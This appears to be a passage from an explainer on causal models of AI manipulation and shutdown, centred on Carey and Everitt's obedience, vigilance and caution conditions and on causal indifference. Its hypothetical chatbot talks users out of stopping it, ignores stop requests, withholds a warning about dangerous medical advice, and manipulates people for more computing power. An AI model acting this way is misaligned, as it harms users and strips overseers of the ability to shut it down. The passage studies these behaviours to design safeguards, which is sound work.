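Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. In the paper's account, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. The diagrams discussed so far have no node for this awareness. A modeller could add one, but awareness would be hard to measure. Users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether they noticed its influence may prompt them to say yes. Researchers disagree about how much covertness matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023)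 treats it as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

To represent harm, the diagram would need a node for how well the person's life goes, separate from the agent's reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A structural causal influence model can express that comparison once someone has supplied the values and decided what "without it" means. For a recommender, it might mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's feed or no platform. Users might become more polarized under some of these than others, so choosing the comparison involves a political judgement.

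### A chatbot that its user may need to stop

Shutting a system down is a case where the difference between influencing and informing has practical consequences. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a highly competent chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation and others would be better off ending it. The chatbot can affect whether a user asks it to stop, and it can also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window. The diagram contains the path

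D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the chatbot says during the conversation. H is the user's request, with H = 0 meaning "stop". D₂ is the chatbot's response to the request, and S records whether the chatbot and any other agents it has created have really shut down. U is the user's utility, which is separate from the chatbot's own reward.

Suppose half the users gain 1 from continuing, the other half lose 3, and stopping is worth 0. If everyone in the second group asks to stop and the chatbot complies, the average gain per user is 0.5. If the chatbot talks half of that group out of asking, the average falls to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, even though the chatbot still complies with every request to stop.

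Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that prevent this:

- **Obedience.** The system shuts down whenever the user asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance.** The user asks whenever carrying on is worse than stopping, judged on what the user can observe. If we write $\mathrm{pa}_H$ for those observations, then $E[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}_H]$ implies H = 0. The user may also ask when there is no need.
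- **Caution.** Shutting the system down leaves the user no worse off than a neutral level on average, so $E[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Vigilance is a property of the user, but the system has to ensure it. Without caution, an obedient chatbot with a vigilant user could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together the conditions guarantee that the user does not lose on average. Where carrying on is worse than stopping, a vigilant user asks and an obedient system stops, so the user gets $U_{S=0}$. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Therefore

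$$E[U] \geq E[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

The guarantee doesn't exclude manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a system that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power could still satisfy all three conditions.

A good result also doesn't mean that the user is in control. A chatbot could confuse its users so that each asks for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. Every user would get the right outcome until one wanted the chatbot to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system and a vigilant person are necessary and sufficient for the outcome to remain at least as good as shutdown when the person's values and requests change, provided the change doesn't make the person less vigilant.

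### No motive to interfere, and none to inform

A natural remedy is to remove the chatbot's motive to influence the request. One method, causal indifference, is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from D₁ to H. The chatbot maximizes

$$E[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + E[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

where $R^N$ is its normal reward and $R^S$ rewards it for being off. Each term fixes the request in advance, so the chatbot can't improve its score by talking the user out of stopping. It also has a reason to stay able to shut down.

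Now suppose the chatbot has been giving dangerously outdated advice about a medicine. A warning would cut the conversation from 20 minutes to 19 even if the user didn't then stop it. If the normal reward is the conversation's length in minutes, and the reward for being off is the same whether or not the chatbot warns the user, silence scores 20 and the warning scores 19. The warning's main benefit is that it would lead the user to ask the chatbot to stop, but the objective ignores that effect. The chatbot therefore stays silent, and the user, unaware of the danger, doesn't ask it to stop.

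Carey and Everitt give an example in which an indifferent agent manipulates the person because the manipulation itself earns a reward. The agent gains nothing from the absence of a shutdown request, but the person is worse off on average than if the agent had shut down. Their proof that causal indifference works has to assume that the agent's best policies are cautious and leave the person vigilant.

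One proposal is to make obedience, vigilance and caution constraints on whatever else the system maximizes. This is sound, but two of the constraints contain the person's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could have the system maximize it directly. Suggested approximations include training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer reversible actions.

In the chatbot example, the user's values are also fixed, so the conversation can't change them. If a conversation can change them, it becomes unclear what counts as vigilance. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he doesn't ask the recommender to stop, so he is vigilant by his new standards but not by his old ones.

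### When removing the motive is enough

Farquhar and colleagues have a reply to much of this, because they designed path-specific objectives for things that nobody can sensibly rank. To stop its recommender from gaining by changing people's votes, a video service doesn't have to decide which party deserves them, or whether Bob was better before or after his conversion. It would have to answer such questions if it rewarded the recommender for good influence instead.

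The designers still have to decide which parts of a person to protect and what default to compare against. These choices are value judgements too, but people who disagree about the ranking may agree on them. For example, voters for rival parties could all object to a video app that profits from changing how people vote.

The reply holds when the system can do its job without changing what its designers want to protect, and when what they want to protect is stable enough to survive side effects. A film recommender meets the first condition for political opinions, and perhaps the second. A maths tutor has to change its students' understanding of maths, though its designers could still protect the students' political opinions. Therapy is harder, because a chatbot could exploit the same moods and habits it is meant to change. The rule that every version of the person must approve offers some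 help here, since a patient can approve of treatment for a phobia both when asking for it and afterwards.

When users may need to stop a chatbot, removing its incentive to manipulate them is enough only if they can learn about its faults from another source. A company could run a separate monitor to report those faults, but it would then have to decide which ones a user would want to hear about.
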